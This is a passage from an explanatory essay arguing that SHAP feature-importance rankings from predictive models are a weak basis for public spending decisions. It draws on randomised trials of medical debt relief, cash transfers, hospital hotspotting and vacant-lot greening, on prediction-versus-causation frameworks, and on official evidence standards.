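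Other features were left out because changing them would not make sense as an intervention. The fifth-ranked feature measures how many households are coping with shortages in ways such as cutting meals. It predicts a crisis well because it is an early symptom of one.

Even the estimate for food prices came close to failing the overlap test. Under IPC/CH, 89% of cases had probabilities outside the 5% to 95% range. Under FEWS NET the share was 97%, which is why that column has no estimate. For rainfall under IPC/CH the share was 68%, and for UCDP conflict events it was 46%. The researchers also capped the probabilities at 5% and 95%. This stops a few cases from dominating the result, but it makes the correction for those cases wrong and the estimate depend more on the outcome model.

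The ranking and the effects are also based on different comparisons. SHAP ranks a feature highly if it separates high-risk places from low-risk ones, and such features tend to be stable. The causal method compares a district's bad months with its other months. Years of expensive food could wear down a family's savings, but neither a three-month window nor a comparison within one district would reveal this. The finding of "no detectable effect" therefore applies only to sudden price rises and the three months that follow. Machefer and colleagues acknowledge that the method made some difference between the ranking and the effects likely.

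Hidden confounding is a further limit. The researchers reported E-values, which measure how strong an unrecorded condition would have to be to explain an estimate away. For UCDP conflict events under IPC/CH, the E-value was 1.42. A hidden condition that made both a conflict shock and a food crisis 1.42 times as likely, after adjustment for the recorded features, could account for the whole 4.9 points. The collapse of local government could plausibly do that. Under FEWS NET, the E-values for the clear effects were somewhat higher, at about 1.5 to 2.0.

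The conflict result is still the more useful one to an aid agency because it holds for two databases and two definitions of a crisis. An agency that had used the ranking to decide what mattered would have put conflict events at the bottom.

### A factor's effect and a programme's effect

Conflict events may raise the probability of a food crisis, but a food agency cannot end a war. Machefer and colleagues did not test any action an agency could take. They suggest using the causal estimates to decide when to act early, for example by releasing aid after fighting breaks out. How much hunger that aid would prevent depends on whether it arrives, who receives it and what they need, and the estimate for conflict includes none of these.

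A programme effect is the change in the outcome that follows from running a particular scheme. It depends on the factor's own effect roughly as follows:

$$\text{programme effect} = (\text{change in the factor}) \times (\text{effect of one unit of the factor}) + (\text{effects by other routes}).$$

In the earlier health example, each unit of food insecurity worsened the health score by 0.1. Vouchers that lowered food insecurity by half a unit would improve health by 0.05 through that route. Suppose families also used the money they saved to pay overdue bills, which reduced adversity by 0.2 units and improved health by another 0.2. The total improvement would then be 0.25, five times what the change in food insecurity alone suggests. A programme can also do less than the factor suggests, as with school budgets, where extra money can help but often does not.

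If a trial finds no effect, the factor may not be a cause, or the programme may have hardly changed the factor, come too late, or needed more time to work than the trial allowed. Checking whether the programme changed the factor helps narrow down the explanation. A successful trial is evidence for the programme as delivered, whatever the factor's rank.

Four well-known programmes that each addressed a condition associated with bad outcomes had widely different results. None of them began with a SHAP ranking. They are also not a systematic sample, so their success rate cannot be used to estimate how often programmes aimed at strong predictors work.

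### Cancelling medical debt

Two in five Americans have medical debt. They are almost twice as likely to be depressed as Americans without it, and about three times as likely to have trouble paying their rent or mortgage. An analyst who trained a model of depression on household surveys could well find medical debt high in the feature-importance ranking. Twenty-two state or local governments had passed programmes to cancel about $10.2 billion of medical debt by August 2024.

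Kluender, Mahoney and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Medical Debt Relief*, tested this policy with a charity that buys unpaid bills from hospitals and debt collectors and forgives them. They ran two randomised experiments between 2018 and 2020, which together cancelled debts with a face value of $169 million for 83,401 people:

| | Hospital debt | Collector debt |
|---|---|---|
| People whose debt the charity cancelled | 14,377 | 69,024 |
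| People in the control group | 61,496 | 68,014 |
| Average debt cancelled | $1,321 | $2,167 |
| Price paid per dollar of debt | 5.5 cents | Less than 1 cent |
| Average time since the medical care | About 15 months | About 7 years |

The programme removed the debts, but people's finances barely changed. In the hospital experiment, the control group had an average of 1.20 accounts past due, and the researchers could rule out a reduction of more than 0.04. A survey of 2,888 people from the same experiment found no improvement in mental or physical health, use of health care or financial wellbeing. The depression rate was 3.2 percentage points higher among people whose debt the charity had cancelled, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ruled out a reduction of more than 0.6 percentage points.

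Before releasing results, the researchers asked academics, charity staff, debt collectors and policymakers to predict them. The median prediction was that depression would fall by 7 points. The questionnaire gave the effects of Medicaid as a benchmark, which may have encouraged high guesses.

Cancellation had two clear effects. For a subset of older debts that the collector would otherwise have reported to credit bureaus, it raised credit scores by 3.4 points and credit limits by $340 on average. In the hospital experiment, people who had a debt cancelled became slightly less likely to pay their other medical bills, possibly because they expected someone to cancel those too. The share with another unpaid bill sent to collectors rose by 1.1 percentage points, from 16.2%.

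The link between medical debt and depression may be largely due to illness and lack of money, which together lead to medical debt and can each cause depression on their own. Kluender and colleagues concluded that, for this type of debt relief, most of the correlations in earlier research did not translate into causal effects.

The treatment was also much smaller than the debt's face value suggests. At 5.5 cents per dollar, an average hospital debt of $1,321 cost the charity about $73. Collectors sell so cheaply because they expect to recover little, so most recipients would probably never have paid much of the money. Cancelling the debt therefore left households with nearly the same amount of money to spend.

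Timing may also matter. Debt relief, which arrives more than a year after the bill, didn't improve mental health, but in an Oregon experiment, giving Medicaid to low-income uninsured adults reduced the rate of depression by 9 percentage points. Insurance may have helped by preventing medical debt, but the experiment doesn't show this, since insurance also pays for treatment.

### Cash for mothers of newborns

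Children in poor families score lower on average on tests of language and thinking than children in richer ones. To find out how much of that difference is due to money, the Baby's First Years trial recruited 1,000 mothers with incomes below the federal poverty line from maternity wards in four American metropolitan areas in 2018 and 2019. The trial randomly assigned each mother to receive either $333 or $20 a month, with no conditions on how she spent it.

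Noble, Magnuson and colleagues (2025) reported the results at age four in *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development*. Among the 891 children they could assess, the larger payment had no statistically significant effect on language, executive function (the ability to plan and control attention), social and emotional problems, high-frequency brain activity, early literacy, spatial perception or the number of developmental diagnoses that mothers reported. An earlier analysis had suggested that children in the larger-payment group had more high-frequency brain activity at about age one.

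The payments raised household income moderately and reduced poverty. The Duke Center for Child and Family Policy's *Regular, Monthly Unconditional Cash Gift Increases Families’ Time and Money on Children* (2025) reports that mothers who received the larger payment also spent more money on their children and more time on early learning activities with them. The programme therefore changed the factor it targeted, and some of the behaviour through which that factor might affect the outcome, without a detectable change in the outcome.

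This weakens the case that a modest rise in income improves these skills by age four, but it is weaker evidence about poverty as a whole. The groups' payments differed by $313 a month, or about $3,750 a year, which leaves most of the gap between a poor family and a comfortable one in place. Low income also tends to go with insecure work, crowded housing and worse schools, which a monthly payment may not change. The trial is also harder to interpret because the federal government paid temporary benefits to families in both groups during the COVID-19 pandemic.

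Some effects may take longer to appear. The payments continued for 76 months, beyond the age-four assessment, and school results could show differences that early tests miss. Until researchers have those results, the trial doesn't justify promising better test scores from a payment of this size.

### Patients who are often in hospital

In the United States, 5% of the population accounts for half of annual health spending. Past hospital admissions predict future ones, so health services can use them to find the patients likely to cost the most. In Camden, New Jersey, the Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers sent teams of nurses, social workers and community health workers to such patients after they left hospital, an approach known as hotspotting. The teams visited patients at home, went with them to doctors and helped them apply for benefits.

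*Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) evaluated the programme by randomly assigning 800 patients to it or to usual care between 2014 and 2017. Every patient had at least two chronic conditions and had been in hospital at least once in the six months before the hospital stay during which they enrolled. Nearly all were out of work. Patients in the programme received an average of 7.6 home visits and 8.8 telephone calls.

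Within six months of leaving hospital, 62.3% of the programme group and 61.7% of the control group, which received usual care, had been readmitted. After adjustment, the programme group's rate was 0.8 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from −6.0 to 7.6.

Hospital admissions fell just as steeply in the control group as in the programme. The entry rules meant that all the patients had been in hospital in the six months before enrolment, and 62.3% of those in the programme returned in the six months after. Without the control group, this 38-point fall would have made the programme look like a great success.

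The cause is regression to the mean, the tendency of people picked at an extreme moment to move back towards their usual state. Suppose a town has 100 people with a lasting illness that gives each an 80% chance of going into hospital in any six months, and another 900 people who each have a 10% chance. In the first six months the hospital admits, on average, 80 people from the ill group and 90 from the other. In the next six months, with no programme at all, 64 of the 80 and 9 of the 90 go back, which is 73 out of 170, or 43%.

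A programme that enrolled all 170 people admitted to hospital in the first period would appear to have cut their admission rate from 100% to 43%. Past admission still strongly predicts later admission in this town, since only about 12% of the people who stayed out of hospital in the first period go in during the second. But many of the 170 were having an unusually bad few months and would have recovered anyway.

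The choice of comparison period can even reverse the result. When the researchers compared the six months after enrolment with a period 12 to 18 months before it, the probability of admission appeared to rise by 29 points. The same problem arises with the households that joined the SNAP food-assistance programme after a bad few months. Similarly, violence will tend to fall in the neighbourhoods where it was worst last year, whether or not the city funds help there.

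The Camden programme may have had a small benefit that the trial was too small to detect. The confidence interval excludes a reduction in readmissions of more than about 6 percentage points. Similar programmes for older patients with simpler needs had cut readmissions by 15% to 45%, and a 15% cut in Camden would have been about 9 percentage points. A smaller reduction could still have been worthwhile for patients.

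Incomplete delivery may explain part of the failure. The coalition aimed to visit each patient at home within five days of discharge and get them to a doctor within seven, but managed both for only 28%. Some patients had no telephone or stable home, and doctors had few free appointments. Finkelstein and colleagues also suggested that connecting patients with existing services may not be enough when their needs are this complex.

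In *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) found lower readmission rates at 30 and 90 days among patients who took part more fully. Three of the five researchers worked for the coalition. Patients were randomly assigned to be offered the programme, but they chose how far to take part, and those who keep appointments may be easier to keep out of hospital anyway. The result therefore depends on how well the researchers could identify control patients who would have taken part to the same extent.

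*Transitional care for the highest risk patients* reports a trial in Singapore that assigned 840 patients with repeated recent readmissions to follow-up by a care team or to usual care. The follow-up did not significantly reduce readmissions within 30 days, although patients who received it were more satisfied.

### Vacant lots and abandoned houses

Philadelphia has run randomised trials of changes to the physical condition of neighbourhoods. These trials are most relevant to the Cleveland ranking, in which the density of poor-quality buildings came first for violent crime with a firearm.

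The earlier trial, *Citywide cluster randomized trial to restore blighted vacant land* (Branas, South and colleagues, 2018), sampled 541 vacant lots in 110 clusters across the city. It randomly assigned each cluster to one of three treatments in the spring of 2013. In some clusters, contractors cleaned the lots, planted grass and a few trees, and put up a low wooden fence with openings. In others they only cleaned the lots, and in the rest they did nothing. The researchers compared police records for the 18 months before and after the work.

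Some lots that contractors had treated deteriorated again, and some untreated lots improved. The researchers therefore calculated two sets of estimates. One compares the clusters as chance assigned them. The other adjusts for lots that did not stay in their assigned condition, by scaling up the difference between the groups. The changes in gun assaults were:

| Treatment, compared with leaving lots alone | All neighbourhoods | Neighbourhoods below the poverty line |
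|---|---|---|
| Cleaned and greened, as assigned | −2.7% | −9.1% |
| Cleaned, with or without greening, as assigned | −4.5% | −10.3% |
| Cleaned and greened, adjusted | −5.8% | −17.4% |
| Cleaned, with or without greening, adjusted | −12.3% | −29.1% |

All eight reductions are statistically significant, and the researchers found no sign that crime had moved to nearby streets. Burglaries also fell, while robberies, thefts and drug offences showed no clear change. Residents near the greened lots reported relaxing and socialising outdoors much more often.

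The abstract gives only the largest of the eight figures, 29.1%, and does not mention the adjustment. The researchers also used this figure to estimate that extending the work to the whole city could prevent more than 350 shootings a year. But the 29.1% applies to poor neighbourhoods and to lots that stay in good condition. A council budgeting for the programme should start from the reductions for clusters as assigned, which are between 2.7% and 10.3%, because some of its own lots will deteriorate too. These smaller reductions may still be good value, since the work cost about $5 per square metre, plus $0.50 per square metre for maintenance.

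Researchers who spent time in two of the neighbourhoods found a plausible explanation for the effect. Drug sellers preferred to work in front of vacant property, where no householder would object or call the police. They also kept guns in cars parked nearby. This kind of evidence helps a city decide which lots to treat and how, and a SHAP score for vacancy could not have provided it.

*Effect of Abandoned Housing Interventions on Gun Violence* (2023) describes a later trial with 258 abandoned houses in 63 clusters. Workers installed working doors and windows, cleared rubbish and weeded in one group of clusters, only cleared rubbish and weeded in a second, and did nothing in a control group. Gun violence rose everywhere during the trial, which ran until August 2020, but it rose least around the fully repaired houses. Gun assaults there were 13.1% lower than in the control group, and weapons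 violations were 8.4% lower. Shootings were 7.0% lower, which could be due to chance.

Clearing rubbish and weeds made no significant difference to gun violence. Both this and the successful treatment addressed the condition of abandoned houses, so a ranking that put that condition first would have supported either. The successful result also calls for some caution, because the groups already differed in one characteristic and some trends before the work began.

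Whether a programme appears to work can also depend on the outcome measured. *Neighborhood Environmental Interventions and Opioid Overdose Rates*, a non-randomised study of Philadelphia, found fewer fatal and non-fatal overdoses where the city had repaired abandoned houses. One-time clean-ups of vacant lots were associated with more non-fatal overdoses. Either result may partly reflect where the city chose to work.

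It is uncertain whether the gains would carry over to other cities. *Building a Culture of Health Through the Built Environment* describes a trial in New Orleans that treated vacant lots and buildings in neighbourhoods with high rates of violent crime. In a summary of the trial's findings on residents' attitudes, Evidence for Action reports a stronger sense of community where the work covered both lots and houses, and less worry about violence where it covered only lots. These attitudes may change before violence falls, but they are not a substitute for measuring violence.

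The Philadelphia trials make it more likely that run-down property also causes some gun violence in Cleveland, but they do not show that the Cleveland ranking is a reliable guide to what to change. The next three features in its ranking for crimes with a firearm were multifamily homes, the percentage of white residents and the percentage of children in private school. The scores do not distinguish these features from run-down property, for which a related programme has worked elsewhere.

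## When is prediction enough to decide where money goes?

Once trials have shown that a programme works, a good forecast may be enough to decide where to spend the money. If a city knows that repairing abandoned houses reduces gun violence, for example, it only has to decide which houses to repair first. This is the best case for using predictive models in public spending.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

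Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, use two decisions about rain to explain the difference between decisions that need causal evidence and decisions that need only a prediction. A policymaker facing a drought is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, which makes sense only if rain dances cause rain. Someone who sees clouds in the morning is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. That person needs only a forecast, because an umbrella doesn't affect the weather and people already know it keeps them dry.

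In symbols, let $X_0$ be the decision, $Y$ the outcome (here, rain) and $\pi$ the payoff. Then

$$\frac{d\pi}{dX_0} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y) + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}.$$

The term before the plus sign is the direct value of the decision, which depends on the level of $Y$. We need a forecast to estimate it, since an umbrella is useful in a storm and a nuisance on a dry day. The term after the plus sign is the change in $Y$ that the decision causes, multiplied by what that change is worth, and we need a causal estimate for it. This second term is zero for the umbrella and the only one left for the rain dance.

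Most social programmes aim to change an outcome, so prediction alone usually isn't enough to decide whether to fund them. It is enough when someone has already established what the programme does and the remaining question is who should get it.

Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of hip and knee replacement for older Americans. The operation relieves pain, but recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year goes through the surgery for little benefit. Doctors know what the operation does, but they need to predict which patients will live long enough to benefit.

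The researchers used records of 98,090 Medicare patients who had the operation in 2010 and trained a model on two-thirds of them, with 3,305 features from earlier insurance claims. Overall, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the tenth of test patients whom the model rated riskiest, 24.2% died in that period. For the riskiest 1%, the paper's table gives 43.5%, but its text gives 56%.

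The researchers then simulated reassigning operations from the riskiest tenth of patients to other eligible patients at medium risk. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, more than three for every futile operation avoided. Whether that trade is fair is a question of values, which forecasting can't settle.

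Kleinberg and colleagues, leading advocates of prediction in policy, write that because the algorithm searches for accurate predictions, it doesn't give very useful guarantees about the coefficients unless the analyst makes many further assumptions. Their work therefore doesn't support reading a model's inner workings as a list of causes.

### The list of places and the list of features

Suppose a city has money to green vacant lots in ten neighbourhoods, and expects greening to cut gun assaults by 9% in any neighbourhood. That is about the reduction the Philadelphia trial found in poor neighbourhoods. If a model forecasts 40 assaults next year in one neighbourhood and 10 in another, greening should prevent 3.6 in the first and 0.9 in the second. The city can therefore choose the ten neighbourhoods with the highest forecasts.

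The 9% had to come from a trial because the model cannot provide it, but the model's forecasts are useful whatever features it relies on. If two models made the same forecasts, the city would send contractors to the same streets, even if poverty ranked first in one and vacancy in the other. The city uses the list of places to decide where to spend, and never uses the feature-importance ranking, which is a separate output of the same software.

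Forecasts should also be compared with what agencies do without them. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out that the alternative is usually a manual rule, a queue or the judgement of individual staff. They cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which an advising scheme guided by student data raised graduation by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the advising and the data together, so it can't show how much the data contributed. They also cite Ludwig and colleagues, who argue that the public return on such tools can be infinite because one agency's algorithm can serve many others. An infinite return here means that the savings cover the whole cost.

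### Choosing places for broadband help

Han tested how much a forecast improves the choice of places. Han picked 8,335 census tracts, a tenth of the total, in four ways and calculated what share of the national shortfall in subscriptions each selection contained:

| How the tracts were chosen | Share of the national shortfall |
|---|---|
| At random | 20.2% |
| Lowest median income | 35.2% |
| Largest predicted shortfall | 38.0% |
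| Largest measured shortfall | 49.8% |

The model beat the income rule by 2.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.3 to 3.7. The gain is real, but the income rule needs only one column of data and no training. The figure for random selection is probably too high, since a random tenth of all tracts should hold about a tenth of the shortfall. A random draw from only the 41,274 tracts that have a shortfall would give 20.2%.

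When Han trained the model on survey figures for 2013 to 2017 and applied it to those for 2018 to 2022, the model's share was 23.3% and the income rule's was 20.1%. The income rule involves no training, so the drop can't be due only to the model becoming outdated.

The government could adopt the policy in the last row of the table today. The census survey already measures subscriptions in every tract, so an agency can rank tracts directly by their shortfall, as Han acknowledges. The 49.8% is somewhat inflated because the same survey figures, errors included, are used both to pick the tracts and to score the choice. A forecast could still help where the survey reaches few households or between releases, but Han didn't test either use.

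Han therefore sees the model's main value in the SHAP values, which break down each tract's predicted shortfall by feature. These are meant to suggest whether to look into subsidies, training or new cables. But that choice depends on what would raise subscriptions, which can't be determined from an accurate forecast alone. The order of the features also changed when Han removed some columns, even though accuracy stayed the same.

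### High risk and high benefit

The greening example assumed the same percentage reduction everywhere, so the places with the most violence had the most to gain. Often nobody knows whether that is true. Liu and colleagues separate two rules for choosing who gets a programme. With $Y(0)$ for a person's outcome without the programme, $Y(1)$ for the outcome with it, and $X$ for the recorded features, an agency can select people for whom

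$$E[Y(0) \mid X] > t \quad \text{(targeting by risk)}$$

or people for whom

$$E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X] > t \quad \text{(targeting by benefit)},$$

where $t$ is a cut-off set by the budget, and $Y$ is coded so that a higher value means greater need in the first rule and a better result in the second.

Suppose a school district has 300 pupils and 100 places in a tutoring scheme:

| Group of 100 pupils | Dropouts without tutoring | Dropouts with tutoring | Dropouts prevented |
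|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Middle risk | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Low risk | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Giving the tutoring places to the high-risk group prevents 5 dropouts, and giving them to the middle group prevents 15. A lottery would prevent 7 on average, so targeting by risk does worse than choosing at random, even though the risk forecasts are perfect. This could happen if the pupils most likely to drop out are dealing with homelessness or illness, which an hour of tutoring can't fix. The Camden hospital programme also chose people for their high past hospital use, and it did not reduce readmissions.

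A model trained on ordinary records can predict who would drop out without tutoring, at least if nobody in the records had tutoring. Predicting who would drop out with tutoring requires a trial, or observational data that meet the assumptions needed for a causal estimate. Kleinberg and colleagues had the same problem, since the patients most likely to die might also have had the most pain to relieve. They found that physical therapy, injections and doctor visits for joint pain did not vary significantly with predicted risk, which is indirect evidence that the patients most likely to die did not have more pain than the others.

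A council may still prefer to help the pupils most at risk of dropping out. Liu and colleagues accept that giving priority to the neediest can be a good reason to target by risk, provided the agency discusses the choice openly. In the example, the scheme would then prevent ten fewer dropouts than it could have.

Risk forecasts can also mislead when people already receive help. In a well-known case from 2015, a model of pneumonia deaths rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals routinely gave them more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide which patients to send home would have withdrawn the care that made these patients low-risk. The forecast was correct for patients treated as usual, but the decision required a forecast of what would happen without that care, which is a causal quantity.

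### Early warnings in Wisconsin schools

Wisconsin has run one of the largest public trials of targeting by risk, though nobody designed it as a trial. Since 2012, its Dropout Early Warning System has used more than 40 features to estimate each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating on time and labelled pupils as low, moderate or high risk. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) followed about 215,000 pupils and found that nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk.

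The forecasts sorted pupils well overall, but their accuracy differed by race. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, the system predicted about 35% for White pupils and about 60% for non-White pupils. A school that helped the pupils with the lowest predicted chances first would therefore reach White pupils before non-White pupils at equal risk.

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped by comparing pupils whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off. Such pupils are nearly alike, so any jump in graduation at the cut-off should come from the label and the attention it brings. Being labelled high rather than moderate risk raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, so the system may have helped a good deal or not at all. An earlier randomised trial of a similar system in 73 schools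 found slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no effect on suspensions or low grades.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed data on individual pupils. They trained one model on all the data and another only on features of the school and district, such as size, budget and average test scores. Each model flagged the 11% of pupils with the highest predicted risk. Of those flagged by the full model, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of those flagged by the other.

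They argue that the difference hardly matters. If an intervention adds 5 percentage points to the chance of any pupil who isn't already almost certain to graduate, it will do equally well in both groups. The conclusion depends on that assumption. If the intervention instead prevented one dropout in ten, it would prevent 3.9 dropouts per 100 pupils flagged in the group chosen with individual data and 3.2 in the other, so using individual data would prevent about a fifth more dropouts. The estimate from Wisconsin is too imprecise to show which assumption is closer to the truth.

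Targeting whole schools also allows changes that can't be made for one pupil at a time, such as smaller classes, and Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it was a more actionable way to improve graduation. But it misses struggling pupils in good schools. In the test data, 10% of pupils had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model but were not flagged by the school-based one.

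The pattern reflects how segregated Wisconsin's districts are. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts, and the researchers warn against applying their result to places like New York City. They conclude more broadly that Wisconsin can already find the pupils who need help but is short of interventions that reliably change their outcomes.

A forecast also has no effect until someone acts on it. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which a tool suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker, but caseworkers largely ignored it. Trials of prediction tools can also give misleading results. In one trial, a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a judge who sees scores for some cases may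 respond to them differently from one who sees them for all, so the measured effect may not hold once a court uses the tool for every case.

### Better forecasts or more places

An agency with a budget increase could spend it on better data or on serving more people. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compared the two. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the population that the programme can serve, and let $\gamma$ be the correlation between the benefit a model predicts for each person and the benefit that person would actually get. If benefits follow a linear model with a bell-shaped distribution, then

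$$\frac{\text{gain from serving slightly more people}}{\text{gain from predicting slightly better}} = \frac{\gamma}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose a model explains 4% of the variance in benefits, so that $\gamma$ is 0.2, and the programme can serve 2% of people. The ratio is then 10, meaning that an extra percentage point of coverage does about ten times as much good as raising $\gamma$ by 0.01. The extra coverage is better value unless it costs more than ten times as much. For benefits that either happen or don't, such as finding a job, the corresponding formula gives a ratio of about 58.

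Many programmes operate under these conditions, with few places and weak forecasts. The result makes sense because, if most people would gain from a programme, helping two of them usually does more good than a long search for the one who would gain most. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) extends the comparison to agencies that want to find the people in greatest need and also concludes that better prediction is not always the most useful investment.

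Perdomo's formula applies only to programmes that do most recipients some good, and it assumes that the agency knows its costs. Better forecasts have extra value for an invasive medical test because they spare people whom the test would harm. The model must also predict benefit. A model that predicts risk may have a much lower $\gamma$ than its accuracy suggests, or even a negative one, as it would for the high-risk and middle-risk pupils in the tutoring example.

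### Index weights that move money

Some public payments depend on a score that combines several social conditions, so choosing the weights in the score is a spending decision. The Area Deprivation Index combines 17 census measures of income, education, employment and housing into one score for each small area in the United States. Medicare has used it to adjust payments to some groups of doctors and hospitals, so that those caring for patients in deprived areas receive more. Critics objected that the index combined the measures without putting them on a common scale, so home values dominated the score and poor neighbourhoods in expensive cities appeared well off.

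A two-measure index shows how this happens. Suppose the score is the poverty rate in percentage points minus the median home value in thousands of dollars, and a higher score means more deprivation. The average area has 15% poverty and homes worth $300,000, with standard deviations of 10 points and $200,000:

| | Poverty rate | Home value | Raw score | Score in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
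| City neighbourhood | 35% | $600,000 | −565 | 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| Small town | 12% | $200,000 | −188 | −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2 |

The money goes to the small town under the raw score and to the city neighbourhood under the standardised score, although both scores weight the two measures equally. Standardising isn't neutral either, because it brings back the kind of units Cain and Watts objected to.

The right weights depend on what the payment is for. If it should cover the extra cost of treating patients from poor areas, an analyst can choose the weights that best predict those costs. This is an umbrella problem, where a good prediction is enough. If the payment should reflect how much care people need, predicted cost is a poor guide. Liu and colleagues note that widely used tools in American health care predict patients' future costs as a stand-in for their health, because billing records are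 easy to get. Very little is spent on people who can't get to a doctor, so weights fitted to past spending would direct less money to the places where care is hardest to reach.

### Can a model predict an intervention without knowing causes?

So far, each case for prediction has relied on causal evidence from somewhere else. Some philosophers think requiring such evidence is too strict. In *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?* (2022), Broadbent and Grote ask whether predicting the results of a public health intervention requires causal knowledge. They argue against imposing causal constraints on machine learning in epidemiology, because these could stop researchers from discovering associations that would change how they classify diseases and risks.

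People often predict the effect of an action without understanding it. The Philadelphia trial established that greening vacant lots changed the number of assaults, which would have justified the greening even if nobody had worked out why drug sellers avoided the greened lots. The model trained without data on adversity forecast households' health accurately but greatly overstated the effect of food insecurity. To predict what vouchers would do, it would need data in which food insecurity had changed for the same kind of reason it would change under vouchers. An analyst therefore needs to know how the variation in the data arose, even without a theory of how vouchers work.

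In *Machine Learning in Public Health and the Prediction-Intervention Gap*, Grote and Buchholz concede that the earlier argument sidesteps this gap, and offer a more modest defence. They argue that causal methods rely on assumptions that often don't hold for social data, and that randomised trials in public health are expensive and scarce. An agency that waited for proof of causes might never act, but it could train a predictive model in weeks. They add that a model that predicts social outcomes very accurately has probably found some stable structure that policy could use.

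That last point is the weakest. The food insecurity model is accurate too, but the structure it has found is adversity, which vouchers do not change. High accuracy is also rare in this field. Grote and Buchholz cite a project in which 160 teams tried to predict the life outcomes of children in a long-running American survey, with poor results.

Grote and Buchholz's best example is a study of heart-attack testing by Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who trained a model on 250,000 emergency visits to one hospital. Doctors were testing many low-risk patients and failing to test many high-risk ones. Staff who tested less cut back on both groups alike, which counts against simply paying for fewer tests. The model's forecasts, combined with this evidence on how doctors behave, helped rule out a plausible reform, but the study found no better one apart from giving doctors the model. Grote and Buchholz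 limit their defence to narrow, routine tasks and say that prediction is most useful when the right intervention is already known, which is close to Kleinberg and colleagues' starting point.

### What the ranking itself can justify

Feature-importance rankings can still support some spending, mostly on data and research. They can help an agency decide which data to collect. The Wisconsin comparison was in effect a drop-column test on a group of features, and it suggests that individual records add little to a system meant only to identify the 11% of pupils most in need. Dropping those records would save money and protect pupils' privacy. If a model instead relies heavily on a feature that the agency measures badly, better measurement may be worth paying for. Both decisions depend on forecast quality, which drop-column importance measures directly.

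Rankings also help analysts catch mistakes before a model affects anyone. Han removed 23 features about internet use before training because they almost revealed the outcome being predicted. If one had been left in, it would probably have appeared at the top of the list and alerted the analyst. When a feature has surprising importance or a surprising sign, as asthma had among the pneumonia patients, that is a reason to check where the data came from.

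A high rank can be a reason to fund a test of a factor, as Pear and colleagues proposed for their Cleveland results. A trial in a few dozen neighbourhoods costs far less than a citywide programme, so weak evidence may justify it. But the ranking shouldn't be the only basis for choosing what to test, because some of the best candidates may be low-ranked factors that policy could change cheaply.

Analysts could also use rankings in descriptive epidemiology, which records who falls ill, where and when, without making causal claims. But simpler methods usually describe better. In the American diabetes study, the SHAP ranking could make diabetes seem only weakly related to running out of food, although a direct comparison of groups showed a clear association. A health department deciding where to send screening vans would learn more from a table of diabetes rates by district, income and age. SHAP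 values are more helpful for finding unusual combinations of conditions that nobody thought to tabulate, and an analyst can then count the cases directly.

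## What standards should a ranking meet before it guides public spending?

Governments and health bodies had rules for judging evidence long before analysts ranked features by SHAP. Those rules concern programmes and treatments, so anyone using a ranking to support spending has to connect its features to something a government could fund.

### What official guidance requires

British government departments must follow the *Green Book* (2026), the Treasury's guide to comparing options, when they plan significant public spending. A proposal needs a theory of change, the chain of cause and effect from the money to the intended result. Officials must support this chain with good evidence, such as evaluations of earlier schemes or academic research, and state their assumptions.

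A ranking offers at most a hint about the link between a social condition and the outcome. It contains no evidence that the proposed programme would change the condition. Officials also need to estimate what would happen under current arrangements, so that they do not credit the programme with "deadweight", meaning improvements that would have come anyway. In the Camden trial, hospital admissions fell as steeply in the control group as in the programme group, so the fall was probably all deadweight.

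Under the Green Book, a ranking of spending options cannot settle a decision alone. Officials rank options by measures such as the ratio of benefits to costs, then weigh the benefits that can't be priced, the risks, the cost to the public purse and who gains. There is even less reason to base a decision on a feature-importance ranking alone, because, unlike a benefit-cost ratio, it includes no estimate of what a programme does or what it costs.

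The companion guide on evaluation, the UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), accepts that machine learning can help evaluators find well-matched comparison groups and see how a programme's effect varies between people. But it warns that techniques built on associations alone "cannot establish causality from data". This warning applies to feature-importance rankings, though it does not mention them. To measure a programme's impact, evaluators need a counterfactual, usually a similar group that did not receive the programme.

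In the United States, the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 sorts the evidence for school programmes into tiers:

| Tier | Evidence that Congress requires |
|---|---|
| Strong | At least one well-designed and well-implemented experiment |
| Moderate | At least one well-designed and well-implemented quasi-experiment |
| Promising | At least one well-designed and well-implemented correlational study with statistical controls for selection bias |
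| Demonstrates a rationale | Good research suggesting that the activity is likely to help, and continuing efforts to study its effects |

The "promising" tier accepts correlations, but a feature-importance ranking alone does not meet it. The law applies the tiers to an "activity, strategy, or intervention", and the top three, including "promising", require a statistically significant effect on pupils' results. A feature such as a pupil's poverty is not an activity, and SHAP values do not test for statistical significance. If a feature recorded attendance at a tutoring scheme, a study of that scheme could qualify, but the analyst would have to account for schools sending struggling pupils to tutors.

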